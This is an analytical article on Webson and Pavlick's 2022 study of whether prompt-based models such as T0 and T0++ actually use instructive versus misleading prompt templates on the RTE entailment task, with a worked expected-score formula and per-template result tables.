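# Do models that score well under misleading prompts understand instructions?

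## Prompts, entailment questions and the kinds of instruction compared

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a language model. It often contains an instruction, which describes in ordinary words the task the model should do. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) asked whether models use such instructions the way people do. They begin by imagining a person who receives two sentences, "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet." and "Weapons of mass ..." The person must respond 0 or 1 and earns a reward for a correct response. Without being told what makes a response correct, the person would probably need a lot of trial and error to find out.

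Now suppose we ask the same person about the same sentences: given the first, is it "definitely correct" that the second is true? The answer is plainly no, and the person needs few examples, perhaps none, to understand the task.

The first version is hard because it doesn't state what to judge, not because it uses digits. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written definitions, contains the same pair and also asks for 0 or 1, but it first defines the answer as 1 if the first sentence clearly entails the second and 0 otherwise. Webson and Pavlick liken the first version to fine-tuning, the standard method of the preceding years, in which a model receives texts with arbitrary numerical labels and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. Prompting resembles the version with the question.

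### Entailment and the RTE dataset

The task in the example is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one piece of text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In the strict sense used in linguistics, A entails B if B is true in every situation where A is. NLI uses a looser notion. In *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, Poliak (2020) describes the task as determining whether the meaning of one sentence can likely be inferred from another, and quotes early guidelines that told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain.

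Two of Poliak's sample pairs show the difference between entailment and non-entailment. If a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, it follows that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults in 14 countries. If Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany, it does not follow that he is a Wimbledon champion. He is one, but the task concerns only what the premise supports.

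Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) is another name for the same task and for a series of annual competitions that produced datasets for it. Webson and Pavlick used the RTE dataset in the *SuperGLUE* benchmark (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). That version merges the data of four competitions, with texts from news and Wikipedia, and has about 2,500 pairs for training, 278 for development and 300 for testing.

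Some of the original datasets had three answers: entailment, contradiction and neutral (the premise doesn't settle the matter). An earlier benchmark, *GLUE* (2018), merged contradiction and neutral into a single "not entailment" answer for consistency. SuperGLUE kept that form, and the Turkish benchmark in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) uses it too. A "no" in RTE therefore covers both the Iraq pair, where the sentences conflict, and the Becker pair, where the premise leaves the matter open. With two possible answers, guessing gets about half the pairs right. Always answering "yes" would score 52.7% on the development pairs, which Webson and Pavlick used for their scores.

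### Templates, target words and rank classification

A language model assigns probabilities to words. To turn those probabilities into a judgement about a pair of sentences, an experimenter has to supply a template and target words. The template is the fixed text that goes around each test pair, such as "Are we justified in saying that ...?". The target words stand for the possible answers, usually "yes" for entailment and "no" for its absence. Webson and Pavlick call the combination a "prompt".

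The procedure has a compact statement in the notation of Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, who call the template a pattern and the assignment of target words a verbalizer. Let x be the pair of sentences, P(x) the text that results from putting the pair into the template, and v(l) the target word for label l. Let M(w | P(x)) be the score that the model gives to word w in the answer position. The model's answer is then

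answer = the label l for which M(v(l) | P(x)) is highest.

With two labels, the answer is "entailment" if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and "not entailment" if it gives "yes" a lower one. This method is called rank classification. Neither word has to be the model's most likely continuation. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.30 to "The", 0.04 to "yes" and 0.03 to "no", its answer counts as "entailment", even though it would most likely start with "The" if it were writing freely.

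Reading off an answer this way takes little compute and gives an unambiguous result, but the model has to choose an answer. It cannot reply that a question makes no sense or ask which of the two sentences the question is about. Capitalization also matters. Webson and Pavlick noticed that GPT-3 often ranked "yes" above "no" but "Yes" below "No" for the same sentence pair. When they compared templates, they kept the target words fixed at "yes" and "no". In separate experiments they varied the target words, using 13 sets in all, including arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog".

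Answers are always marked against the entailment key, whatever the template asks. The scored task, meaning the one whose correct answers decide the mark, is therefore always entailment. The named task is the one the prompt literally asks for, which may be different.

### Testing with and without labelled examples

In a zero-shot test, the model receives only the filled-in template. In a few-shot test, it also receives a small number, k, of examples with their correct answers. "Few-shot" refers to two quite different procedures.

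In one method, the experimenter puts k labelled examples into the template, updates the model's weights to make the right target word more probable, and then tests the updated model on new pairs. Schick and Schütze used this method, as did Webson and Pavlick with most of their models, for values of k from 4 to 256. Webson and Pavlick trained on the same examples up to 30 times. They repeated their runs with four different draws of examples, because results from a small set can depend on which examples are drawn.

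The other procedure, priming (also called in-context learning), does not change the model's weights. The k examples and their answers go into the prompt, ahead of the test pair, and the model continues the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) call this "few-shot" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. Webson and Pavlick used priming for GPT-3 because the limits on OpenAI's fine-tuning service made the first method impractical. They could fit only 16 examples into the model's input, but they drew new examples for each test pair, so GPT-3 received far more than 16 distinct examples over a whole test. They warn that its scores are not directly comparable with those of the updated models at the same k.

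In both procedures the labelled examples carry entailment answers, even when the template around them names another task.

### The models

All the models in the 2022 paper date from 2021 or earlier. Their sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights.

- ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, fills in a missing word in a text; it served as the baseline.
- T5 takes one text as input and produces another; the versions tested had 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and some extra training in ordinary next-word prediction.
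- GPT-3, from OpenAI, predicts the next word and has 175 billion parameters.
- T0 is T5 after instruction tuning, in sizes of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.
- T0++ is the 11-billion-parameter T0 with more datasets in its instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, meant to help a model handle new tasks. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built T0 by converting existing datasets into prompted form. Thirty-six contributors wrote the prompts, and the main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should be able to understand them. The researchers kept four kinds of task out of T0's training, including entailment, which they chose because most people find it intuitive without being trained in it. T0++ was trained on some of the data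 withheld from T0, but not on any entailment data.

Webson and Pavlick chose entailment as their scored task mainly because T0 and T0++ had been trained on many kinds of prompts but none for entailment. A model trained on thousands of prompted entailment pairs might recognise the format and answer as it had in training.

### Five kinds of template

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates and sorted them into five kinds. In the table, {1} stands for the premise and {2} for the hypothesis.

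| Kind | What the added text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Asks whether the premise supports the hypothesis | {1} Are we justified in saying that "{2}"? |
| Misleading, moderate | Names a task related to entailment | {1} Can that be paraphrased as: "{2}"? |
| Misleading, extreme | Names a task unrelated to entailment | {1} Is this a sports news? {2} |
| Irrelevant | Inserts a sentence that names no task | {1} Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "{2}"? |
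| Null | Adds nothing | {1} {2} |

The ten instructive templates deliberately vary in strictness. One asks whether the hypothesis is "guaranteed true", another whether "we should assume" it. The moderately misleading templates ask whether the two texts share words or mean the same thing, or whether one paraphrases or summarizes the other. Like entailment, these tasks relate two texts, but a model that did them as asked would generally score poorly on entailment. The extremely misleading templates ask whether the text is grammatical, French, positive in sentiment or sports news, or whether it starts with "the".

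Instructive templates naturally put the hypothesis in quotation marks and end with a question mark. Webson and Pavlick gave the irrelevant templates the same punctuation so that it would not become a hidden difference between the kinds. As a result, an irrelevant prompt names no task but still gives a slight hint, because it ends in what looks like a question about the hypothesis.

The main comparison also always put the premise first, then the template text, then the hypothesis. Null templates were the exception, since only their order can vary. The authors wrote all the templates in the main comparison before evaluating them, so that they could not keep only the wordings that suited their argument.

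*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with human participants, reuses 22 of these templates with light edits. It combines the two kinds of misleading template into one category and calls the task that a template names the "surface task".

### The belief that prompts work as instructions

By 2021 researchers had good evidence that putting examples into templates raised scores when labelled data were scarce. The common explanation was that the added text helped models as instructions help people, by describing the task. Webson and Pavlick say that much of the literature assumes this without stating it, and they name three works that argued for it openly.

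Schick and Schütze give the clearest argument that a task description can supply information that a few examples leave out. They imagine three restaurant comments. One praises the best pizza the writer ever had, another says that better sushi is available for half the price, and the last calls the pizza average and not worth the price. The first two have different labels. The third comment's label is unclear from these examples, because the labels might depend on the dish or on whether the writer mentions price. Once someone says that the task is to spot remarks about price, it is obvious that the third comment gets the same label as the second. The argument holds for any learner that can use the description, but whether a given language model can do so is an empirical question.

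Brown and colleagues observe that people can usually do a task after hearing "a brief directive in natural language", such as a request to say whether a sentence describes something happy or something sad, whereas the language systems of the time needed thousands of labelled examples. They present the prompt as a way of specifying a task to GPT-3. Their position is more guarded than the one Webson and Pavlick ascribe to them, because they decline to say whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. They also point out that even people can find an instruction ambiguous when no example comes with it.

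In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) made the most literal comparison with people. They collected the instructions that paid online workers had followed to produce existing datasets, turned them into 61 tasks, trained models on some of the tasks and tested the models on the rest. They concluded that models, like the workers, benefit from instructions. But their "instructions" include worked examples, on average about five good ones and two bad ones per task. Webson and Pavlick object that a benefit from the instructions as a whole shows little about whether the task description alone helps.

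Sanh and colleagues, with Webson among them, called the belief "the leading hypothesis" about why prompts succeed but stayed agnostic about it. Their caution is reasonable, because a template could raise scores for reasons unrelated to its meaning, for instance by making the input look more like text the model has seen before. Telling these explanations apart requires changing what the prompt asks for and checking whether the score changes. Webson and Pavlick's test assumes that a reader who understands prompts, and is willing and able to follow them, will score higher on the scored task with instructive prompts than with misleading ones. Webson and colleagues later labelled this ordering assumption A1.

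## Why a reader who understands should score lower on misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick base the ordering on what they would expect of a person with a reasonably easy task, who should do better with a clear instruction than with a misleading one, irrelevant chatter or nothing at all. This sounds obvious, but understanding an instruction does not by itself settle anyone's score. For misleading prompts, the argument needs five premises:

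1. The reader grasps which task the prompt names.
2. The reader does that task.
3. The reader can do both the named task and the scored task.
4. The two tasks often have different answers.
5. Nothing else reveals the scored task.

If all five hold, the reader will often lose marks for answering the named task correctly. Two pairs from the previous section show this with the template "Is this a sports news?" The pair about the 60,643 interviews isn't sports news, so a reader who follows the template answers "no" and loses the mark, because the entailment key has "yes". The Iraq pair isn't sports news either, but its key is "no", so the reader earns the mark by luck. Over a whole dataset, this reader would get about half the marks, but could get nearly all of them with an instructive template.

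### How each premise can fail

Only the premise that the reader grasps the task concerns understanding. Someone who doesn't know the word "paraphrase" might take "Can that be paraphrased as ...?" to mean "Can we conclude from that ...?". They would then do entailment under both kinds of prompt and score the same on both, so the gap would disappear. Other misunderstandings don't remove the gap. Someone baffled by the prompt may guess and score about half, still well below a good score with an instructive prompt. "Is this a sports news?" appears between two texts, so "this" could refer to either, but neither reading has much to do with entailment, so choosing the wrong one wouldn't close the gap. A gap can therefore appear without understanding, and Webson and Pavlick treat it as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

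A reader can also understand the prompt but do something else, which Webson and Pavlick call a lack of compliance. Training can produce this in a model. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a test of instructions that conflict with models' training habits, includes requests for deliberately wrong answers. Training data rarely include such requests and generally call for correct answers. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) cites a similar finding, that models pick the correct option in a multiple-choice question even when told to do otherwise. A model with an equally strong habit of judging entailment would score the same on misleading and instructive prompts.

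Webson and Pavlick reply that non-compliance alone cannot explain their results, because a model that ignored its prompts entirely would score the same with every kind of template, and their models did not. This argument rules out total disregard of the prompts, but it is weaker against a model that follows the prompt on some pairs and not others, or that follows some kinds of instruction more readily than others.

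The competence premise covers both judging entailment and doing the task that the misleading prompt names. A reader who can't judge entailment gets about half the answers right even with an instructive prompt, so a misleading prompt has little room to lower the score. Webson and Pavlick concede that this makes the zero-shot results of models without instruction tuning ambiguous, since those models scored barely above chance. A reader who judges entailment well but can't do the named task will guess under the misleading prompt and get about half the answers right, which is still a lower score than with an instructive prompt.

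A model might also lack competence in a less obvious way, by judging entailment with a shortcut such as counting shared words. It could then use the same calculation for questions about entailment, paraphrase and similar wording, and give the same answers even if it could tell the questions apart. Webson and Pavlick consider the general form of this objection, that models never reason about entailment and would be sensitive to instructions if they did. In preliminary experiments, their models transferred reasonably well to HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts in entailment judgements. They conclude that complete reliance on shortcuts is unlikely, which leaves partial reliance possible.

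Whether a misleading prompt has different answers from the original task depends on the data. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) describes how annotators collected the pairs for the first RTE competition. For one subset, they took two translations of the same text, one by a machine and one by a person, and adapted them into a premise and a hypothesis. A correct translation counted as entailment. On these pairs, "Does that have the same meaning as ...?" has nearly the same answers as an entailment question, because two correct translations of a text should mean the same thing. A reader could therefore follow this misleading prompt exactly and lose almost no marks.

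Labelled examples most clearly violate the last premise. Their labels answer the entailment question, so a reader who wants a high score has a reason to ignore the stated instruction. Earlier training on entailment prompts also provides clues, but T0 had no such training.

Many models of the time couldn't do entailment well enough without labelled examples for a gap between good and misleading prompts to show. Labelled examples made them good enough, but also showed them which task was being scored. Webson and Pavlick concentrated on few-shot tests because competence was less of a concern there. That made it safer to assume the models could do the task, but less safe to assume they needed the instructions to identify it.

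### The expected score

For tasks with two possible answers, a short formula shows how much each premise contributes. It uses four quantities, all between 0 and 1:

- a is label agreement, the share of test pairs on which the named task and the scored task have the same answer.
- c is compliance, the share of pairs on which the reader does the named task. On the rest, the reader does the scored task.
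- m is the reader's accuracy on the named task.
- s is the reader's accuracy on the scored task.

Consider a pair on which the reader does the named task. With probability m the reader gets that task right, and the answer earns a mark if the two tasks agree on the pair, which happens with probability a. With probability 1 − m the reader gets the named task wrong. As there are only two answers, a wrong answer to the named task is the right answer to the scored task whenever the two disagree, which happens with probability 1 − a. Adding the pairs on which the reader does the scored task instead gives

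score = c[ma + (1 − m)(1 − a)] + (1 − c)s.

With an instructive prompt the named task is the scored task, so the score is simply s. Write o for the expression in square brackets, which is the score of a reader who always obeys. Subtracting the misleading score from s gives

gap = c(s − o).

The ordering assumption therefore holds only if the reader sometimes obeys the misleading prompt and would score higher by doing the scored task than by obeying. For example, suppose a reader judges entailment with 90% accuracy, and always obeying the misleading prompt would score 53%. If the reader obeys on half the pairs, the score with the misleading prompt is about 71%, a gap of 19 points. If the reader obeys on only one pair in ten, the gap is less than four points.

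A low c does not distinguish misunderstanding from non-compliance. A reader who mistakes the prompt for an entailment question and one who understands it but judges entailment anyway both have a low c. A reader who obeys at first and then works out the scored task from labelled examples also has a low c. A reader who guesses can be treated as doing the named task with m = 0.5, which makes o equal to one half regardless of the label agreement.

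Under the formula, a reader who understands can also score higher with a misleading prompt. A reader who does the named task perfectly scores *a* under that prompt, and *a* can be larger than *s*. Suppose the named task agrees with entailment on 65% of pairs and the reader's accuracy on entailment is 60%. This reader understands and follows every instruction, yet scores five points higher with the misleading prompt. Webson and Pavlick exclude such cases by requiring the task to be reasonably easy, which keeps *s* high.

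The formula assumes that the reader's errors on the named task are equally likely whether or not the two tasks agree, but in practice errors may cluster. For example, someone asked whether a sentence summarizes a passage may say "yes" to a true but minor detail. That answer is wrong about the summary, but it is scored as correct because the sentence does follow from the passage. With a = 0.65 and m = 0.8, an obedient reader scores 59% if errors are independent of whether the tasks agree, 85% if every error falls on a pair where they disagree, and 45% if every error falls on a pair where they agree.

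### Label agreement for particular prompts

In the cases below, the reader always obeys the prompt and never makes a mistake on the named task (c = 1 and m = 1), so the expected score equals the label agreement.

Webson and Pavlick work out the expected score for one misleading prompt, "Is this grammatically correct?" They say that every RTE example is grammatical because experts wrote the data. A reader who answered that question would therefore say "yes" every time and score 52.7%, the share of development pairs whose answer is "yes".

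The claim about grammar is slightly too strong. In *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues explain that they left that year's texts unedited, so systems had to cope with typographical errors and ungrammatical sentences. SuperGLUE's version of RTE includes data from that competition. But this hardly affects the expected score, which would be 52.2% if one text in ten were ungrammatical and grammaticality were unrelated to entailment.

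The same reasoning applies to any named task unrelated to entailment. If its answer is "yes" for a share p of the pairs, label agreement is 0.527p + 0.473(1 − p), which is always between 47.3% and 52.7%. For "Is this French?", agreement is 47.3%, because the texts are English and the answer is always "no".

For tasks related to entailment, working out how often the labels agree requires a count of actual pairs, and Webson and Pavlick provide a small one. One of them labelled 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments, one paraphrase, and five or eight acceptable summaries, depending on how strict the judgement was. Label agreement can be calculated from these counts if the paraphrase and summaries are all among the 17 entailments, which is likely because a good paraphrase or summary shouldn't add anything to the original.

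For the paraphrase question, the tasks have the same answer for 14 of the 30 pairs (about 47%): the one paraphrase and the 13 pairs that are neither entailments nor paraphrases. For the summary question, they have the same answer for 18 or 21 pairs (60% or 70%). The sample is small and one person labelled it, and chance alone gives each figure a standard error of eight or nine points. The sample also has a higher share of entailments (57%) than the development pairs. Adjusting for that moves the paraphrase figure to about 50% and the summary figures to about 63% and 72%.

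| Named task | Answers of an obedient reader | Expected score on entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (instructive) | Match the key | 100% |
| Is it grammatical? | Almost always "yes" | About 52.7% |
| Is it French? | Always "no" | 47.3% |
| Is it a paraphrase? | Nearly always "no" | About 47% (small sample) |
| Is it a summary? | "Yes" for 5 to 8 pairs in 30 | 60 to 70% (small sample) |

Paraphrases are scarce because the texts are, on average, much longer than the hypotheses. Hypotheses in the RTE competitions stayed at around eight words, while Bentivogli and colleagues report that the average text grew from about 25 words in the first competition to around 100 in the fifth. An eight-word sentence can follow from a long paragraph but can rarely restate all of it, though it is more likely to pass as a summary. Webson and Pavlick's count therefore suggests that the summary template is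 a weaker example of a moderately misleading prompt than the paraphrase template. A model could score 65% under the summary prompt either by following it perfectly or by judging entailment with mediocre accuracy.

Small changes of wording can also alter label agreement. One of the 2022 templates asks whether most words of the premise appear in the hypothesis. Since the premise is usually several times longer, the literal answer is almost always "no", and a model that followed the instruction would score about 47%. In 2023, Webson and colleagues reversed the question, asking whether most words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The answer to that is "yes" much more often, and it may correlate with entailment. In the third RTE competition, the premise contained on average 71% of the hypothesis's words for entailed pairs and 54% for the others. But the organizers of the first competition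 noticed afterwards that its pairs with very high overlap were more often not entailments. Label agreement for a question about shared words therefore depends on which year's pairs are in the test.

Label agreement also matters for few-shot tests, because it determines how soon labelled examples cast doubt on the prompt. A labelled pair contradicts a misleading prompt only if the two tasks disagree on it. The chance that k randomly drawn examples all fit the named task is a raised to the power k. For the grammar question, four examples all fit with a probability of about 8%. For a summary question with 65% agreement, the probability is 18% at four examples and about 0.1% at 16. A careful reader would usually have reason to doubt the instruction after four examples, the smallest number in Webson and Pavlick's few-shot tests. The ordering assumption in those tests is therefore about how quickly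 scores rise. With enough examples, even a reader who fully understands the prompt should show little or no gap.

### Pairs on which the two tasks always disagree

When a prompt gives an unrelated task, a reader who follows it scores almost the same as one who guesses. A reader who follows the instruction and calls every text grammatical gets 52.7%, while one who tosses a coin for each development pair gets 50% on average, give or take three points. The score alone isn't enough to tell these readers apart, but their individual answers are, since the first reader never says "no".

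This can be fixed by choosing test pairs for which the named task and the scored task never have the same answer. Label agreement is then 0, and the formula reduces to c(1 − m) + (1 − c)s. The table compares the two designs for several readers. All except the guesser do the named task perfectly and entailment with 90% accuracy.

| Reader | Score when a = 0.527 | Score when a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the prompt | 53% | 0% |
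| Obeys on half the pairs | 71% | 45% |
| Always judges entailment | 90% | 90% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

A reader who obeys the prompt now scores 0%, and one who guesses scores 50%. The gap between full obedience and full disregard also grows from 37 points to 90, so an experimenter needs fewer pairs to see where a reader falls. Webson and colleagues later designed their experiment with human participants this way.

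The design has two weaknesses. First, a reader who obeys half the time scores close to a guesser. Only a separate check can distinguish them, such as a few pairs with an instructive prompt, on which the guesser would still get half right. Second, a bias towards one answer can look like obedience. If the named task is grammaticality and all the texts are grammatical, a = 0 requires pairs whose entailment answer is always "no". Someone who presses "yes" without reading would then score 0, just as a perfectly obedient reader would. An experimenter can guard against this by including other named tasks for which the obedient answer is "no".

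### Irrelevant and null prompts

Under the 2022 argument, a reader who understands instructions should score low when they are irrelevant or absent, as well as when they are misleading. Webson and colleagues list the first two predictions separately, as "instructive > irrelevant" (A2) and "instructive > null (no instruction)" (A3).

A2 and A3 cannot rest on the premises above, because an irrelevant or null prompt names no task for the reader to understand or follow, and label agreement has no meaning. They require instead that a reader without a usable instruction won't settle on the scored task anyway. Let d be the probability that the reader falls back on entailment as a default task, and suppose that the reader otherwise guesses. The expected score is then ds + (1 − d)/2, which is (1 − d)(s − ½) lower than with an instructive prompt. If the reader is 90% accurate on entailment (s = 0.9),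 the score falls to 50% when the reader never defaults to entailment, but only to 82% when the reader does so four times in five.

There is some reason to expect a high d with irrelevant prompts. The reader sees a passage, a stray remark about zoning, and a short quoted statement followed by a question mark, and has to say "yes" or "no". The natural reading is that the question asks whether the statement is true according to the passage. Understanding may even help the reader recognise that the remark about zoning is irrelevant and ignore it. With a misleading prompt, a reader who understands tends to do a different task from the one being scored. A small gap between instructive and irrelevant prompts is therefore much weaker evidence of poor understanding than a small gap between instructive and misleading ones.

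Null prompts give the reader fewer clues about the task, since they lack even the question mark, so A3 is the safer of the two predictions for entailment. But A3 can come true for a reason that has little to do with instructions. One of the null templates puts the hypothesis before the premise. Order matters in entailment, so a reader who sensibly asks whether the earlier text supports the later one would judge the pair backwards. A short sentence seldom entails a long paragraph, so this reader would mostly answer "no" and score around 47%.

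A3 also depends on the kind of task. Removing the instruction from an exam-style multiple-choice test leaves the question and its options, and most readers would know what to do with them. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) removes the instruction in an experiment on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, to test whether models can infer the task from the question and options alone. If they can, the instruction adds little, and a reader who understands it should score the same with or without it.

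## Zero-shot results by prompt

A zero-shot test suits the ordering assumption best, because no labelled examples reveal which task is being scored. But the models in the 2022 paper that lacked instruction tuning, including GPT-3, were too weak to be tested this way. Webson and Pavlick could reproduce the zero-shot score that Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3, but only with Brown and colleagues' exact template. With every other template, including instructive ones, GPT-3 performed at chance.

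That leaves T0 3B, T0 11B and T0++, so the zero-shot evidence from 2022 concerns one family of early instruction-tuned models.

### Averages for each kind of prompt

The paper's appendix gives the accuracy of every template on the RTE development pairs. Averaging those accuracies by kind gives the following.

| Kind (number of templates) | T0 3B | T0 11B | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive (10) | 65.7% | 75.7% | 82.4% |
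| Misleading, moderate (5) | 65.3% | 71.0% | 73.1% |
| Misleading, extreme (5) | 64.8% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| Irrelevant (5) | 60.5% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Null (2) | 62.3% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

In T0 3B, the smallest model, instructive prompts have no real advantage over misleading ones. The first three means lie within a point of each other, and without the template about French, the extremely misleading prompts would average 66.8%, above the instructive ones. T0 3B is mediocre at judging entailment, but its accuracy is high enough to show whether it follows instructions. A reader with 65.7% accuracy would lose about 15 points by following the unrelated instructions, and T0 3B lost one.

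T0 11B lost 14 points with the extremely misleading templates but fewer than 5 with the moderately misleading ones. T0++ lost 19 points with the extreme templates and 9 with the moderate ones. So T0++, the model with the most instruction tuning, shows the ranking that Webson and Pavlick expected of a person.

The overlaps between templates show the same pattern as the averages. Nine of the ten misleading templates scored within the range of the instructive ones for T0 3B, four for T0 11B, and only one for T0++.

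Webson and Pavlick tested the differences with a t-test and a rank test, treating each template as one data point. T0++ was the only model in the paper that scored significantly higher with instructive templates than with every other kind. T0 11B scored significantly higher with instructive templates than with every kind except moderately misleading ones. For T0 3B, only the difference between instructive and null templates was significant.

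With only ten data points in one group and five in the other, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence by itself. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge this and argue instead from how small the differences are. That argument works for T0 3B but is weaker for T0 11B, where they see "no practical difference" between instructive and moderately misleading templates. The gap is 4.7 points, and a plain t-test on the published accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.06.

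The null results deserve little weight. Each model has only two null templates, and the two scores listed for T0++ are identical to those for T0 3B, which looks like a copying error. The significant result for T0 3B is also hard to reconcile with the published numbers. One of its null templates scored 64.3%, the same as one of the instructive templates, and a t-test on the listed scores is far from significant.

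### A null result on pronouns

Webson and Pavlick also ran a preliminary zero-shot test of T0 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the task is to decide whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun in a sentence. They used eight instructive templates, which asked, for example, whether the pronoun "refers to" or "stands for" the noun. In eight extremely misleading templates, they asked instead whether the pronoun married the noun, ate cakes with it or was its cousin. T0 scored 62.1% on average with the instructive templates and 62.0% with the misleading ones, which was not a significant difference.

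The individual scores weaken this evidence that T0 ignored the questions. T0 scored exactly 63.46% with five of the eight misleading templates and one instructive template, as one would expect if it gave the same answer to every item. If that answer was "no", it would be the right response to nearly all the questions about marriages and cakes, but giving it to the instructive questions as well would mean that T0 couldn't do the scored task. The test then couldn't show whether T0 understood its prompts, because a model that followed the misleading prompts perfectly would also score 63.46% with them.

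### T0++ one prompt at a time

The averages for T0++ hide large differences between templates of the same kind. The table below compares its score on each misleading template with the score of a reader who obeys the template perfectly. The last column shows how often T0++ would have to obey the template to get its score, if it judged entailment with 82.4% accuracy the rest of the time. These values come from the expected-score formula in the previous section.

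| What the template asks | T0++ | Perfectly obedient reader | Implied compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it grammatically correct? | 77.6% | 52.7% | 16% |
| Can it be paraphrased as ...? | 76.2% | 47 to 50% | About 18% |
| Does it have the same meaning? | 75.5% | 47 to 50% | About 20% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 73.7% | 47 to 53% | 25 to 30% |
| Are there lots of similar words? | 73.3% | Unknown | Unknown |
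| Do most of the words appear in the other text? | 70.8% | About 47% | About 33% |
| Can it be summarized as ...? | 69.7% | 60 to 70% | 57 to 100% |
| Does it start with "the"? | 65.0% | 47 to 53% | 50 to 59% |
| Is it sports news? | 53.1% | 47 to 53% | 84 to 99% |
| Is it French? | 48.4% | 47.3% | 97% |

The grammar template is Webson and Pavlick's main example. T0++ scored 77.6% with it, 25 points more than a reader who judged grammar would get. With fewer than 280 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of two and a half to three points, so chance can't explain the difference. The value in the last column is (82.4 − 77.6) / (82.4 − 52.7) = 0.16, so T0++ behaved as if it judged entailment on about five pairs in six.

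Webson and Pavlick add that T0++ achieves the same accuracy with a proper instruction, "Are we justified in saying ...?" The two scores differ by one test pair. But that instruction scored lowest of the ten instructive templates, which ranged from 77.3% to 86.6%. The grammar template scored nine points lower than the best of them, and the implied compliance rises to 27% when measured against that template and falls to zero when measured against the worst. The gap between the grammar template and an average instruction is therefore within T0++'s spread across instructions for the same task, so the 16% is a rough figure.

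The paraphrase and same-meaning templates support the same conclusion, since T0++ got about three quarters of the pairs right and a reader who followed the instructions would get about half. The formula doesn't show why. T0++ may have ignored the word "paraphrased", or it may have interpreted it so loosely that it counted anything that followed from the text as a paraphrase.

The summary template doesn't provide evidence either way. Its 69.7% score is equally consistent with a model that obeys perfectly but has a lenient idea of a summary and one that judges entailment on some pairs and summaries on others. The problem is worse for T0 3B, because its accuracy on entailment (65.7%) is about the same as the score for perfect obedience. It scored 64.6%, but any mixture of the two tasks would have given about 65%.

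T0++, at the bottom of the table, scored 48.4% with the French template, within about a point of the score expected from perfect obedience, but this may not show that it obeyed. Three of the five irrelevant templates, which name no task to obey, gave nearly the same result: 50.2% for the remark about zoning, 50.9% for a sentence about the mathematician Gauss, and 48.0% for one about boiling bonito flakes. Perhaps some inserted sentences, including the question about French, disrupt the model's performance.

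T0 11B's score of 52.7% with the French template is another reason for caution. Answering "yes" every time would give exactly that score, and "yes" is the wrong answer to the question. A mixture of answers could produce the same score, so this doesn't prove that T0 11B misread the question. Counting each model's "yes" and "no" answers would help to find out. T0++ probably understood the question about French if it says "no" to almost everything there but gives a mixture of answers after the remark about zoning. If it says "no" to almost everything in both cases, its "no" about French isn't a sign of understanding.

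Compared with T0 11B, the extra instruction tuning in T0++ lowered the scores for some extremely misleading templates and raised them for others. The scores for French, sports news and "the" fell by three to six points, as they should if the model was getting better at following instructions. But the score for sentiment rose by more than 10 points and the one for grammar by almost 14. Both of those questions contain a word that could be read as a verdict on the statement itself ("positive" for sentiment and "correct" for grammar). A model that responded to "Is this ... correct?" but ignored "grammatically" would be judging something close to entailment. This is only a guess, but rewording the templates could be an easy way to test it.

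Scores for the irrelevant templates are split just as sharply. Their mean is 57.7%, but three scored around 50%, while the complaint about inflections in Middle English scored 72.2% and a question from Plato about piety scored 67.2%. If T0++ either defaulted to judging entailment or guessed on each pair, it judged entailment for about two thirds of the pairs after the remark about inflections and for hardly any after the remark about zoning. The same two templates beat the other three by at least six points in all three models. All five have the same punctuation around the hypothesis, so something in the sentences must cause the difference, but it isn't obvious what.

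Webson and Pavlick find it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% after reading the remark about inflections. They are guessing how people would respond, and their guess is doubtful if people judge entailment by default.

### Different scores for the same request

A gap between instructive and misleading prompts is more informative when prompts with the same meaning score alike, but for T0++ they often don't. "Does this imply that ...?" scored 86.6% and "Does it follow that ...?" scored 78.0%, though few people would see a difference between the two questions. Differences in strictness don't explain the spread, since "Is it guaranteed true that ...?" is a much stricter question than "Should we assume that ...?" and both scored 82.3%. Moderately misleading templates lowered the score by an average of 9.4 points, almost exactly the gap between the best and worst instructive templates.

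Such differences arise partly because models do better with wordings used in their training. *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference, compared instructions from the models' training collections with new ones that 36 graduate students in the field wrote for over 80 tasks. All the instructions were appropriate to the task, but the unfamiliar ones lowered average accuracy in all five models tested, by between 2.2 and 5.6 points. T0++ lost 2.8 points overall, which was not statistically significant, but its accuracy on tasks with two possible answers fell from 66.1% to 54.7%.

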